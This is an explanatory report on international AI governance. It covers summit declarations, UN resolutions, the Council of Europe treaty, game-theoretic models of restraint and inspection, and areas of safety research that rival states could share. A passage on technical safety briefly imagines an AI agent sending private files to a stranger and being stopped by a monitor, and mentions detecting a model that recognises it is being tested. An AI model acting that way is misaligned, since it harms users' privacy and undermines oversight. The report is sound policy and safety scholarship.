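# AI Governance Measures That Could Attract International Consensus: Joint Safety Research, Transparency and Mitigation Before Release

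## What governments have already agreed on AI

International AI governance consists of the agreements, forums and shared projects through which states try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Governments held their first summit on AI safety in November 2023 and have since produced a series of declarations, several UN General Assembly resolutions and one treaty. Much of this work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, but people all over the world use them or are harmed by their misuse.

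A binding agreement between states creates duties under international law, normally once a state has signed and ratified a treaty. A non-binding agreement, such as a summit declaration, states intentions, and a government that ignores it may damage its reputation but breaks no law.

"Consensus" has two meanings here. In UN procedure, it means adoption without a vote. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and the text passes if nobody does, so a state that dislikes it can keep quiet. In the broader sense, consensus means agreement that includes the United States, China, the European Union and many developing countries. A resolution can easily pass without a vote and still provide little evidence of what its supporters would do at home.

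Three kinds of measure come up repeatedly. Governments can study the risks of AI together. They can ask for transparency, which can mean that developers disclose information about their models or that people are told when they encounter AI or its output. They can also ask for pre-release mitigation, in which a developer tests a model for severe risks and reduces them before releasing it.

### The summits

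The UK hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) reports that both the United States and China agreed to the declaration. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria also agreed, which makes it a consensus in the broader sense.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) touches on all three kinds of measure. Signatories resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and affirmed that frontier developers have ["a particularly strong responsibility"](#) for safety, including through testing and evaluation.

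The Bletchley Declaration also encourages developers to be open, as far as the context allows, about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. But it only affirms and encourages. It sets no deadlines, and the signatories created no body to check what followed.

A smaller group went further the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a meeting at which ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed collaboration between governments and developers on testing. China is not listed among the countries.

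The Seoul summit of May 2024 kept this division. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names the same ten countries and the EU. Their leaders supported creating AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks) and noted a set of voluntary promises by companies. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they promised to coordinate their work on AI safety science.

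Ministers from a wider group of countries met on the second day of the AI Seoul Summit. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the EU, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, the signatories agreed to develop compatible testing regimes and shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's dangers become unacceptable without safeguards. This programme is more specific than Bletchley's. Most of the Bletchley countries accepted it, but China, Brazil and Ireland are not on the list.

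The Paris statement of February 2025, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, moved the focus away from safety. It dealt mainly with access, jobs, energy use and market concentration, and included safety as one of many desirable qualities. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed it, along with the EU. The United States and the UK declined. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

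More than 80 countries, including China, the UK and, once again, the United States, endorsed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration is entirely voluntary. It focuses on spreading the benefits of AI and, for security, relies on voluntary industry measures. The closest it comes to joint safety work is a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that countries can choose to use.

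### UN resolutions and a European treaty

UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations that do not bind states, although the Assembly can use one to create a new UN body. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United States drafted. In July 2024 it adopted resolution 78/311, led by China, on capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Both passed without a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's text.

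The American resolution is detailed for a text that 193 states allowed to pass. Member states encouraged testing and risk mitigation before AI systems go into use, as well as tools such as watermarks or labels that help people recognise AI-generated content. But each of these items leaves governments free to act according to their own priorities and circumstances. The resolution also covers only non-military AI.

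A third resolution, 79/325, created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) says the purpose is to coordinate on certain issues, not to enforce a universal approach, and notes that this mandate also excludes military AI.

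The one treaty came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United States, the UK and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and it then binds only those that have ratified it.

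The convention's duties are firmer than anything in the summit texts. Parties must adopt transparency requirements, including for identifying AI-generated content, and must seek to ensure, where the context calls for it, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human. They must also require testing before a system's first use, "where appropriate". But the convention gives governments wide leeway. It excludes national defence, states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and for private companies a government may choose "other appropriate measures" in place of the convention's own obligations.

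### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by the permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia. Any UN member could attend, and the UN counts delegations from 163 countries. Under resolution 79/325, the agenda included trustworthy AI, compatible national rules, human rights and open-source software. The UN grouped the agenda into four themes.

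The organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. For many states, the pressing problem is having too little advanced AI. Most other groups put safety first.

The result shows in the Co-Chairs' Summary, an 18-page document of 8 September 2026. In UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN's digital technology office sets out the four areas where the Co-Chairs saw "emerging convergence":

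- AI holds promise for development but carries risks, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring existing efforts together.

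This list does not include joint safety research, testing before release, labels on AI output or warnings about incidents. It also omits "red lines", or outright prohibitions, although IISD reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had named them as one of his four priorities in Geneva. The Co-Chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the ["scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance"](#), as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

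Agreement on even the third item is weaker than it appears. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compared the statements that delegations made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. The recurring theme was access to the technology, and the article argues that this is the one that could deliver commitments.

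The omissions do not necessarily mean that governments rejected these measures. At a side event in Geneva, researchers launched a study of how the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates deal with extreme AI risks. According to FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the areas of convergence included evaluation before deployment, safety testing and incident reporting. This is only one study, and similar domestic policies do not show that these governments would sign a common text. Still, it suggests that there may be more common ground than diplomats have used.

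Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold negotiations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priority areas. These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement from which the Dialogue grew. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only this one further session.

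### Two rival groupings

While the UN process seeks everyone's participation, Washington and Beijing have each been gathering partners of their own.

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, ten partners joined: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24 signatories. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The practical work so far concerns trade. For example, a planned pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities would speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals by checking their origin.

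China's counterpart to Pax Silica is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, President Xi Jinping took up the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a platform for deeper international cooperation on innovation. Unlike Pax Silica, it is to be a standing organisation, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai.

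Neither grouping centres on safety rules. Both offer partners something they want, whether a secure place in the chip trade or a share in AI development, which may explain why they have grown quickly. Joining one also does not stop a country from supporting policies that other members reject. Germany and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and three months later their leaders endorsed a call for much stricter control of AI than the United States will accept.

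### Breadth against demands

Finland and Norway initiated that call, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which appeared on 21 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders back it, from countries including Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They want mandatory testing before deployment, outside evaluation and a system for sharing reports of serious incidents. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that his country would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. The United States and China instead agreed that month to hold their own dialogue.

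The texts largely support the idea that more governments agree when less is demanded of them. The United States and China both accepted language about testing and transparency at Bletchley and in the General Assembly, but they have not jointly accepted any duty. China is absent from texts that go beyond encouragement to shared thresholds or legal requirements, and the United States is also absent from those that make testing mandatory.

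The Paris statement required little of its signatories, yet the United States and Britain did not sign it, so mild wording does not guarantee broad support. A country's absence from an agreement also does not always mean that it refused to join. China took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe convention, so its missing signature is poor evidence of what it would reject in a forum it had helped to shape.

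| Agreement | Breadth | Joint research | Transparency | Pre-release mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China | Support for a research network | Encouragement to developers to disclose risk plans | Affirmation that developers should test |
| UN resolution 78/265, 2024 | Adopted without a vote | General encouragement | Encouragement of labels and watermarks | Encouragement of testing before use |
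| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Cooperation on safety science | General principle | Work towards shared thresholds and compatible tests |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The EU, US, UK, Canada, Japan and others, without China | Exchange of information | Binding duties on ratifying states | Binding duty to require testing "where appropriate" |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, with China, without the US and UK | Shared knowledge on jobs and energy | General principle | No specific demand |
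| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries, with the US and China | Voluntary sharing of tools | No specific demand | Voluntary industry measures |
| Geneva convergence list, 2026 | Co-Chairs' reading of a meeting of 163 delegations | Knowledge-sharing in general | No specific demand | No specific demand |
| Call for Control, 2026 | 22 leaders, without the US, China, UK and France | Wider access to scientific expertise | Open safety protocols and shared incident reports | Mandatory tests and independent evaluation |

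## What makes a measure acceptable to rival governments

Governments agree more readily when a text asks little of them, but that is only a rough guide to what rivals will accept. The United States turned down the mild Paris statement on AI, yet it signed demanding arms treaties with the Soviet Union. Five conditions give a better idea of a measure's chances:

1. Each side gains, even if the other side gains too.
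2. Neither side gives up much competitive or military advantage.
3. The measure exposes no secrets.
4. Each side can check that the other complies.
5. The measure resembles law or practice that the parties already have.

An agreement can succeed without meeting all of these conditions. The START treaty of 1991 required both superpowers to give up a large share of their long-range nuclear weapons and let inspectors into their missile bases. Both governments wanted the cuts and could check them, which seems to have outweighed the sacrifice. A measure that fails several conditions at once is much less likely to succeed.

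The two leading AI powers have different objections to international agreements. Chatham House argues that the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to let an agreement constrain them when it can regulate them at home. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential training processes or to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. These are the think tank's judgements, not official positions, and it expects that a crisis could change the politics.

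The most convincing inspections often reveal the most secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is rare because the transparency that would reassure one side can threaten the other's security (summarised in Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*).

A government can sign a familiar measure without facing domestic opposition. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) contrasts the EU, which has binding testing requirements for some AI systems, with the United States, which relies on executive orders, voluntary disclosure and non-binding guidance. A text that encourages testing therefore suits both, whereas a requirement suits only the EU.

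### Three small games

Game theory is the study of choices in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. The numbers below are invented and stand for how much a government values each outcome. They illustrate why only some kinds of cooperation need inspectors.

Suppose three countries could fund research into making AI models safer. The project costs 10 and, because the results are public, gives each country a benefit of 6. A country that pays alone ends up with 6 − 10 = −4, so no country does. If all three split the cost equally, each pays about 3.3 and comes out about 2.7 ahead.

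If two countries are willing to go ahead without the third, they each pay 5 for a net gain of 1, while the third gets 6 without paying. Every country would therefore prefer to be the one that doesn't pay. The partners can deal with this by starting only when all three have committed, since a country that refuses then gets 0 instead of 6. But even when one country freeloads, the two that pay are still better off than with no project, so a shared research programme can tolerate some freeloading.

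A common labelling standard is easier to sustain. In a simple example, two governments must choose between formats A and B for marking AI-generated images. If they choose the same format, each gets a benefit of 2, because software in one country can read labels from the other. Otherwise each gets 0. Once both use A, a government that switches alone loses its benefit of 2, so neither needs to check that the other is still using A.

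The difficulty arises earlier, when the two countries choose the format. If American companies already use A and Chinese companies use B, then A might be worth 3 to the United States and 2 to China, and B the reverse. Both countries would rather accept the other's format than have none in common, but each will push for its own. The result also applies only to the choice of format, so a company that profits from passing off AI images as real still has a reason to leave the label out.

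Restraint is the hard case. Two rivals consider holding back a dangerous kind of AI development, with these payoffs (the first number in each pair is country A's):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by racing whatever B does: 4 instead of 3 if B shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by showing restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, also uses it to represent capability races, and uses coordination games to represent standard-setting.

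Suppose each country has a probability *p* of catching the other cheating early enough to start racing too, so that the cheat gets 1 instead of 4. A cheat then gets 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p* on average. Restraint holds when 4 − 3*p* ≤ 3, so *p* must be at least one third. Inspections could therefore be good enough even if they missed up to two thirds of violations.

That result depends on the payoff from undetected cheating. If that payoff were 10, restraint would require 10 − 9*p* ≤ 3, so *p* would have to be at least 7/9, or about 78 per cent. Chatham House describes the race between America and China as a contest for a strategic advantage that no rival could match. A government that believes such an advantage is possible will want very reliable inspection before it agrees to hold back.

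Even with good detection, a government that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Inspection makes mutual restraint stable once both governments expect it, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

Negotiators can also try to change the payoffs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips that could help enforce an agreement, uses a similar model of two rival blocs. In that model, an agreement is more stable if breaking it adds little to a country's chance of winning the race, or if keeping it removes more of the risk of catastrophe. The first condition would lower the 4 in the table, and the second would raise the 3. If the 3 rose above the 4, neither side would want to cheat on a restrained partner, and mistrust would be the only remaining obstacle to an agreement.

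Inspection costs money too. Each country gains 2 more from mutual restraint than from mutual racing, so neither would pay more than 2 for the monitoring that makes restraint possible. Gan finds a similar limit in a more detailed model, in which a leading and a following country pause development of very advanced AI. The pause is sustainable only while the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the pause.

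In Gan's model, a pause needs more monitoring the longer it lasts, because computing power keeps increasing. A secret programme could then reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other side would have less time to respond. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but under 6 months two years later. With Gan's example numbers, the agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start. If both countries also carry out matched, verified safety research, the limit rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

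Gan assumed the national payoffs and took much of the scenario from other people's judgements, so the months are illustrations, not forecasts. They are less believable than the general conclusion that an inspection system may become inadequate after governments sign.

### What the games leave out

In the games, each country cares only about its own score, but rivals often care about the gap between their scores. If each government valued its own score minus the other's, mutual restraint would be worth 3 − 3 = 0 and mutual racing 1 − 1 = 0, while undetected cheating would be worth 4. Mutual restraint would then be no better than mutual racing, and any chance of escaping detection would be tempting. Real governments probably fall between these extremes. That makes protection against a common danger, such as criminals misusing AI, easier to agree on than a rule that affects who leads.

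Each country in the games also acts as a single player that knows all the payoffs. In practice, companies build the models. Chatham House points out that these companies have commercial reasons to resist disclosure and inspection, and that governments often lack the expertise and legal power to examine the models. A government might therefore sign an agreement in good faith and fail to carry it out. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and one that considers the risks exaggerated may not value restraint at 3.

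The simpler model also omits time and uncertainty. Governments deal with each other for decades, so the fear of losing future cooperation can discourage cheating even without formal inspection. But evidence of cheating is often ambiguous, and a false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Even Gan's larger model counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm a country might suffer from what inspectors learn.

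### The least enthusiastic party

The political scientist Arild Underdal described the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 study of fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. Under this law, if a measure needs the consent of every significant party, and they judge it purely on its own merits, it will go no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept.

If one government would accept mandatory testing of AI models, another a duty to publish test plans, and a third only encouragement, the text they all agree on will only encourage testing. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe AI looks much like such a text. Chatham House similarly complains that the UN's consensus procedure risks weakening a text to win broad support.

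*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) sets out several limits to the law. Some international bodies decide by majority vote, so one reluctant state can't block a decision. The order of voting can also affect the outcome. The law assumes that countries go their own way if talks fail, but often an earlier agreement stays in force. A government that prefers the earlier rules can then veto weaker ones, so requiring unanimity can keep the more ambitious rules in place.

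AI has little of this protection because there are few earlier rules to fall back on. If talks about testing fail, each country does what it would have done anyway. Supporters of stronger measures can get around Underdal's law by leaving reluctant governments out, as the Seoul ministers in effect did when they agreed on shared risk thresholds without China. But a testing agreement that omits a country with leading AI developers would not cover some of the most important models. Supporters can instead offer reluctant governments something else they want in exchange for accepting the measure.

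### Why high compliance can mean little

A modest agreement can look very successful once it is in force. In the 1990s, a group of scholars observed that states usually keep their treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish them. They concluded that most violations come from vague wording, lack of capacity or unexpected social and economic change, and that help and discussion work better than sanctions. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that states usually comply but doubted these conclusions.

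States tend to avoid treaties that they expect to break, so a good compliance record may reflect easy commitments. Researchers have compared this to a school board member who attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has not. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her own orchestras switched to easier music.

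Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty offers larger benefits but also a larger reward for cheating. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish violations by raising tariffs again. A 5 per cent cut needs a threat of only two periods of punishment, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

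The history of arms control between rival governments partly supports this. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was building none. Its successor let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and signatories repeatedly violated it. For example, it allowed them to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers were closer to 36,000.

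The nuclear treaties at the end of the Cold War fit less well. START cut warheads by about 40 per cent, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces abolished a whole class of missiles, yet neither had formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so the cuts may have been close to what a changed Russia would have done anyway. This is reasonable for START but less persuasive for the 1987 treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it dissolved.

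Trade is better evidence for their view. Under the old world trade rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members had authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation almost automatic.

AI declarations require little change from those who sign them. Perfect compliance with a promise to encourage testing would show very little about whether the agreement had any effect, especially if the leading developers were already testing their models. A better measure is whether any government or company changed its plans because of the agreement.

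### Could a shallow agreement deepen?

Defenders of modest agreements reply that even a weak one can bring officials and scientists together, produce shared evidence and provide a framework for stronger rules. The treaties on the ozone layer are the best-known example.

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of information, but it did not limit any chemicals. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries received an extra ten years.

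Downs and colleagues counted even the Montreal Protocol as shallow. They noted that most of the emissions cuts came before countries ratified it. They quoted the economist Scott Barrett, who thought the treaty might not have increased global net benefits much compared with no cooperation, and James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who found that it codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make.

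But in 1990 the parties to the Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Later amendments added other chemicals, and nearly every country joined. Within seven years, an agreement to study a problem had grown into a ban, which is strong evidence that shallow agreements can deepen.

The Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence that agreements deepen by themselves. Scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole and traced it to CFCs, which strengthened the case for a ban, while chemical companies developed substitutes, which lowered its cost. The Protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could tighten the timetable for everyone, which removed the single-country veto that Underdal's law depends on. Downs and colleagues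 would expect deeper rules to come with stronger incentives like these.

Money also helped. China and India had objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had largely caused. The 1990 amendment created a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover the extra costs developing countries faced in giving up the chemicals, and the parties planned a larger fund if China and India joined. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

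The Bletchley Declaration resembles the Vienna Convention in its support for joint research, but it is not a treaty and has no procedure for adding binding rules. Three years later, it has no counterpart to the Montreal Protocol. Binding rules are also harder to agree on for AI than they were for CFCs. Inspectors could measure CFC production in tonnes, but governments have no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Refrigerators still kept food cold with substitute chemicals, while a country that gives up a powerful AI model may have nothing equivalent to replace it.

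### Capacity-building as an exchange

Most developing countries would give up little by supporting tests for frontier models, because they don't build such models. They may also see little to gain. According to Camelli and de Mooij, more than 150 countries have no major AI computing hubs, and 118 take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance. Chatham House finds that many of these governments put access to infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of writing their own rules.

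Developing countries are likely to want capacity-building in return for their support. Wealthier countries would provide computing power, training or money, and developing countries would back common safety measures and help to apply them. Developing countries have bargaining power because they form a large majority in the UN and no agreement can be called global without them.

In the UN's consultations, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

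Governments could choose both capacity-building and safety, because the questionnaire behind this ranking let each participant select up to four themes for urgent action. The questionnaire appears in the response from the OECD (2026). First place probably means that more governments chose capacity-building than any other theme, but ITU's announcement doesn't give the totals or separate rich governments from poor ones. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, so the concern for safety is unlikely to have come only from wealthy countries.

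Camelli and de Mooij have designed a package that would make the exchange explicit. Governments would negotiate a single framework with several annexes. One annex would set up common tests for frontier models, and another would provide shared computing power, regional centres and possibly a voluntary trust fund. A state that cared little about the tests could support the whole framework to gain access to the shared resources.

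In a submission to the UN, the Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society group, asked governments to recognise the principle behind such a deal, "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, which comes from environmental law, all countries share a duty but richer ones carry more of it.

However, people in developing countries want more than access. The Global South Alliance asked UN ODET and the other organisers for agreed "red lines" against unacceptable uses of AI. Aneja and Gupta object to the assumption that more AI is always better, which they think distracts from the question of who profits when a risky technology spreads. A government might therefore accept a deal on computing power that many of its citizens think is a bad one.

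Rich countries may also fail to deliver. Speakers at a July 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that China's new AI cooperation organisation offered no clear commitments. They suggested that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Several participants questioned what the American-led Pax Silica offered, though many of its signatories hoped for continued access to American frontier models.

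Competition between the two powers could improve their offers to developing countries but weaken the link between those offers and safety. The ozone fund paid to replace particular chemicals, so auditors could check whether a factory had changed over. A new data centre does not show that its owner will support common testing rules. Donors would have to attach conditions, and a government that disliked them could turn to a rival supplier with less demanding ones.

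## Safety research that rival countries can share

Safety research can protect people in every country, but a joint project might also help one country's companies build more powerful models, or show a foreign partner where that country's computer networks are weak. Rival governments therefore need to know which kinds of research they can safely share.

Technical safety research is work in computer science, engineering and mathematics that aims to make AI systems safer. It includes four common activities:

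- Alignment means making a model behave as intended. For example, people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot, and developers train it to give more answers like the ones people preferred. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.
- Evaluation means measuring what a model can do and how it tends to behave. In an "uplift study", one group attempts a task with a model's help and another attempts it without, so researchers can see how much difference the model makes.
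- Interpretability means studying the calculations inside a model. Researchers might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the model recognises a test.
- Monitoring means watching a system in use and stepping in when something goes wrong. For example, a program might stop an AI agent, a system that can act on its own, from sending private files to a stranger.

### How cooperation can hurt a participant

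*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines what a government risks when it works on AI safety with a rival. The paper defines cooperation as either joint projects or separate work towards an agreed goal, and describes four ways a participant could lose by cooperating.

Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere through capability externalities, which are gains in what AI systems can do that come as a by-product of safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one example. People prefer answers that are useful as well as harmless, so training a model on their preferences also makes it a better product.

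Cooperation could also help a rival catch up. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an American model scores 80 on some scale of ability and a Chinese model scores 60. A joint discovery that adds 5 points to both moves the frontier to 85 but leaves the gap at 20. If the American partner already knew the technique, its score might stay at 80 while the Chinese score rises to 70, which halves the gap without moving the frontier. A leading country might therefore refuse a project that a follower considers harmless.

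A project could expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers may need to know how the grid's defences work.

Finally, a partner could use the project to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software that both sides use, or by using shared computers for another purpose.

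### Four areas compared

Bucknall and colleagues applied these concerns to four areas in which cooperation is under way or has prominent supporters. The first, verification mechanisms, are tools for checking claims about AI systems, including a country's claim that it is keeping an agreement. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, and evaluation covers methods for testing models.

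| Concern | Verification mechanisms | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances capabilities everywhere | Unlikely in most cases | Unlikely if they record existing knowledge | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Unlikely directly, but developers may train towards a test |
| Helps a rival catch up | Avoidable if the tool checks only agreed facts | Minimal | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | A real risk if partners share ways to draw out a model's best performance |
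| Exposes secrets | Possible, especially with chips and data centres | Avoidable if partners leave out sensitive topics | Possible if it builds on national systems | High for cyberattacks, low for false or biased content |
| Gives openings for harm | Hidden backdoors | No direct opening, but countries may skew standards | Backdoors and misuse of computing power | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

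They judged verification mechanisms and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification suits cooperation because it usually confirms what a party has already claimed. An evaluator might try to discover what data a developer used to train a model, whereas a verifier would only check the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, follows the same idea. Members may use only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so each country knows in advance how much the others can see.

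Rivals also have a reason to develop these tools together. If one country builds a checking tool alone, the other may suspect it contains a backdoor that makes cheating look like compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

The favourable assessment of verification doesn't apply to every project. A tool built into AI chips may require detailed knowledge of those chips, and an inspector who counts processors in a data centre may also learn how its security works. Software that checks whether an image came from an AI model is much less likely to reveal sensitive information. Governments would do better to judge each project separately than to approve verification as a whole.

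Rival countries can work together on protocols because each partner writes down what it already knows, and neither needs access to the other's models. They might agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to assess a developer's safety plan. They can also review published research together. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to one such review, the May 2024 interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.

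The main danger with protocols is political, because countries and companies have long used international standards to promote their own technology. Bucknall and colleagues note that China can require foreign companies in China to follow telecommunications standards that favour Chinese companies, though they consider such misuse the exception.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A computer cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. General testing software is safer. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes used two such programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, in a joint trial.

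Evaluation carries some risk even though it doesn't change the model, because techniques for finding the most a model can do can also be used to improve it. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers have since written the instruction into some of their products.

For this assessment, Bucknall and colleagues drew their concerns from theories of international cooperation and reasoned about how each might apply. They didn't run joint projects and measure what each partner gained. They also left out the benefits of cooperating in each area, didn't claim that their list of risks was complete, and didn't advise against cooperation in the harder areas.

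All the authors worked at Western institutions, so Chinese officials might consider different information sensitive. But at least one Chinese scholar takes a similar view on verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong wants scientists in China, the United States, Europe and Singapore to work out together how outsiders can check a model without seeing its weights or trade secrets.

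### A reporting form and a training method

If American and Chinese developers agreed on a standard form for reporting evaluation results, it could follow *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which lists what a report should record: the system version, the test environment, the task, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the definition of success, and the assumptions that link the result to a real risk.

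Such details matter because the same model can get very different scores. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Two laboratories could honestly report 10 per cent and 65 per cent if one allowed the model a single attempt at the task and the other allowed ten.

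A common form would not make either side's models more capable or give either side access to the other's computers. It could still help a rival catch up if the methods section included the exact instructions that produced the best performance. To avoid this, the partners could record the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools available, but omit the instructions. Each side could also leave out tests that touch on national security. The form would make results comparable, but it wouldn't prevent either side from lying about them.

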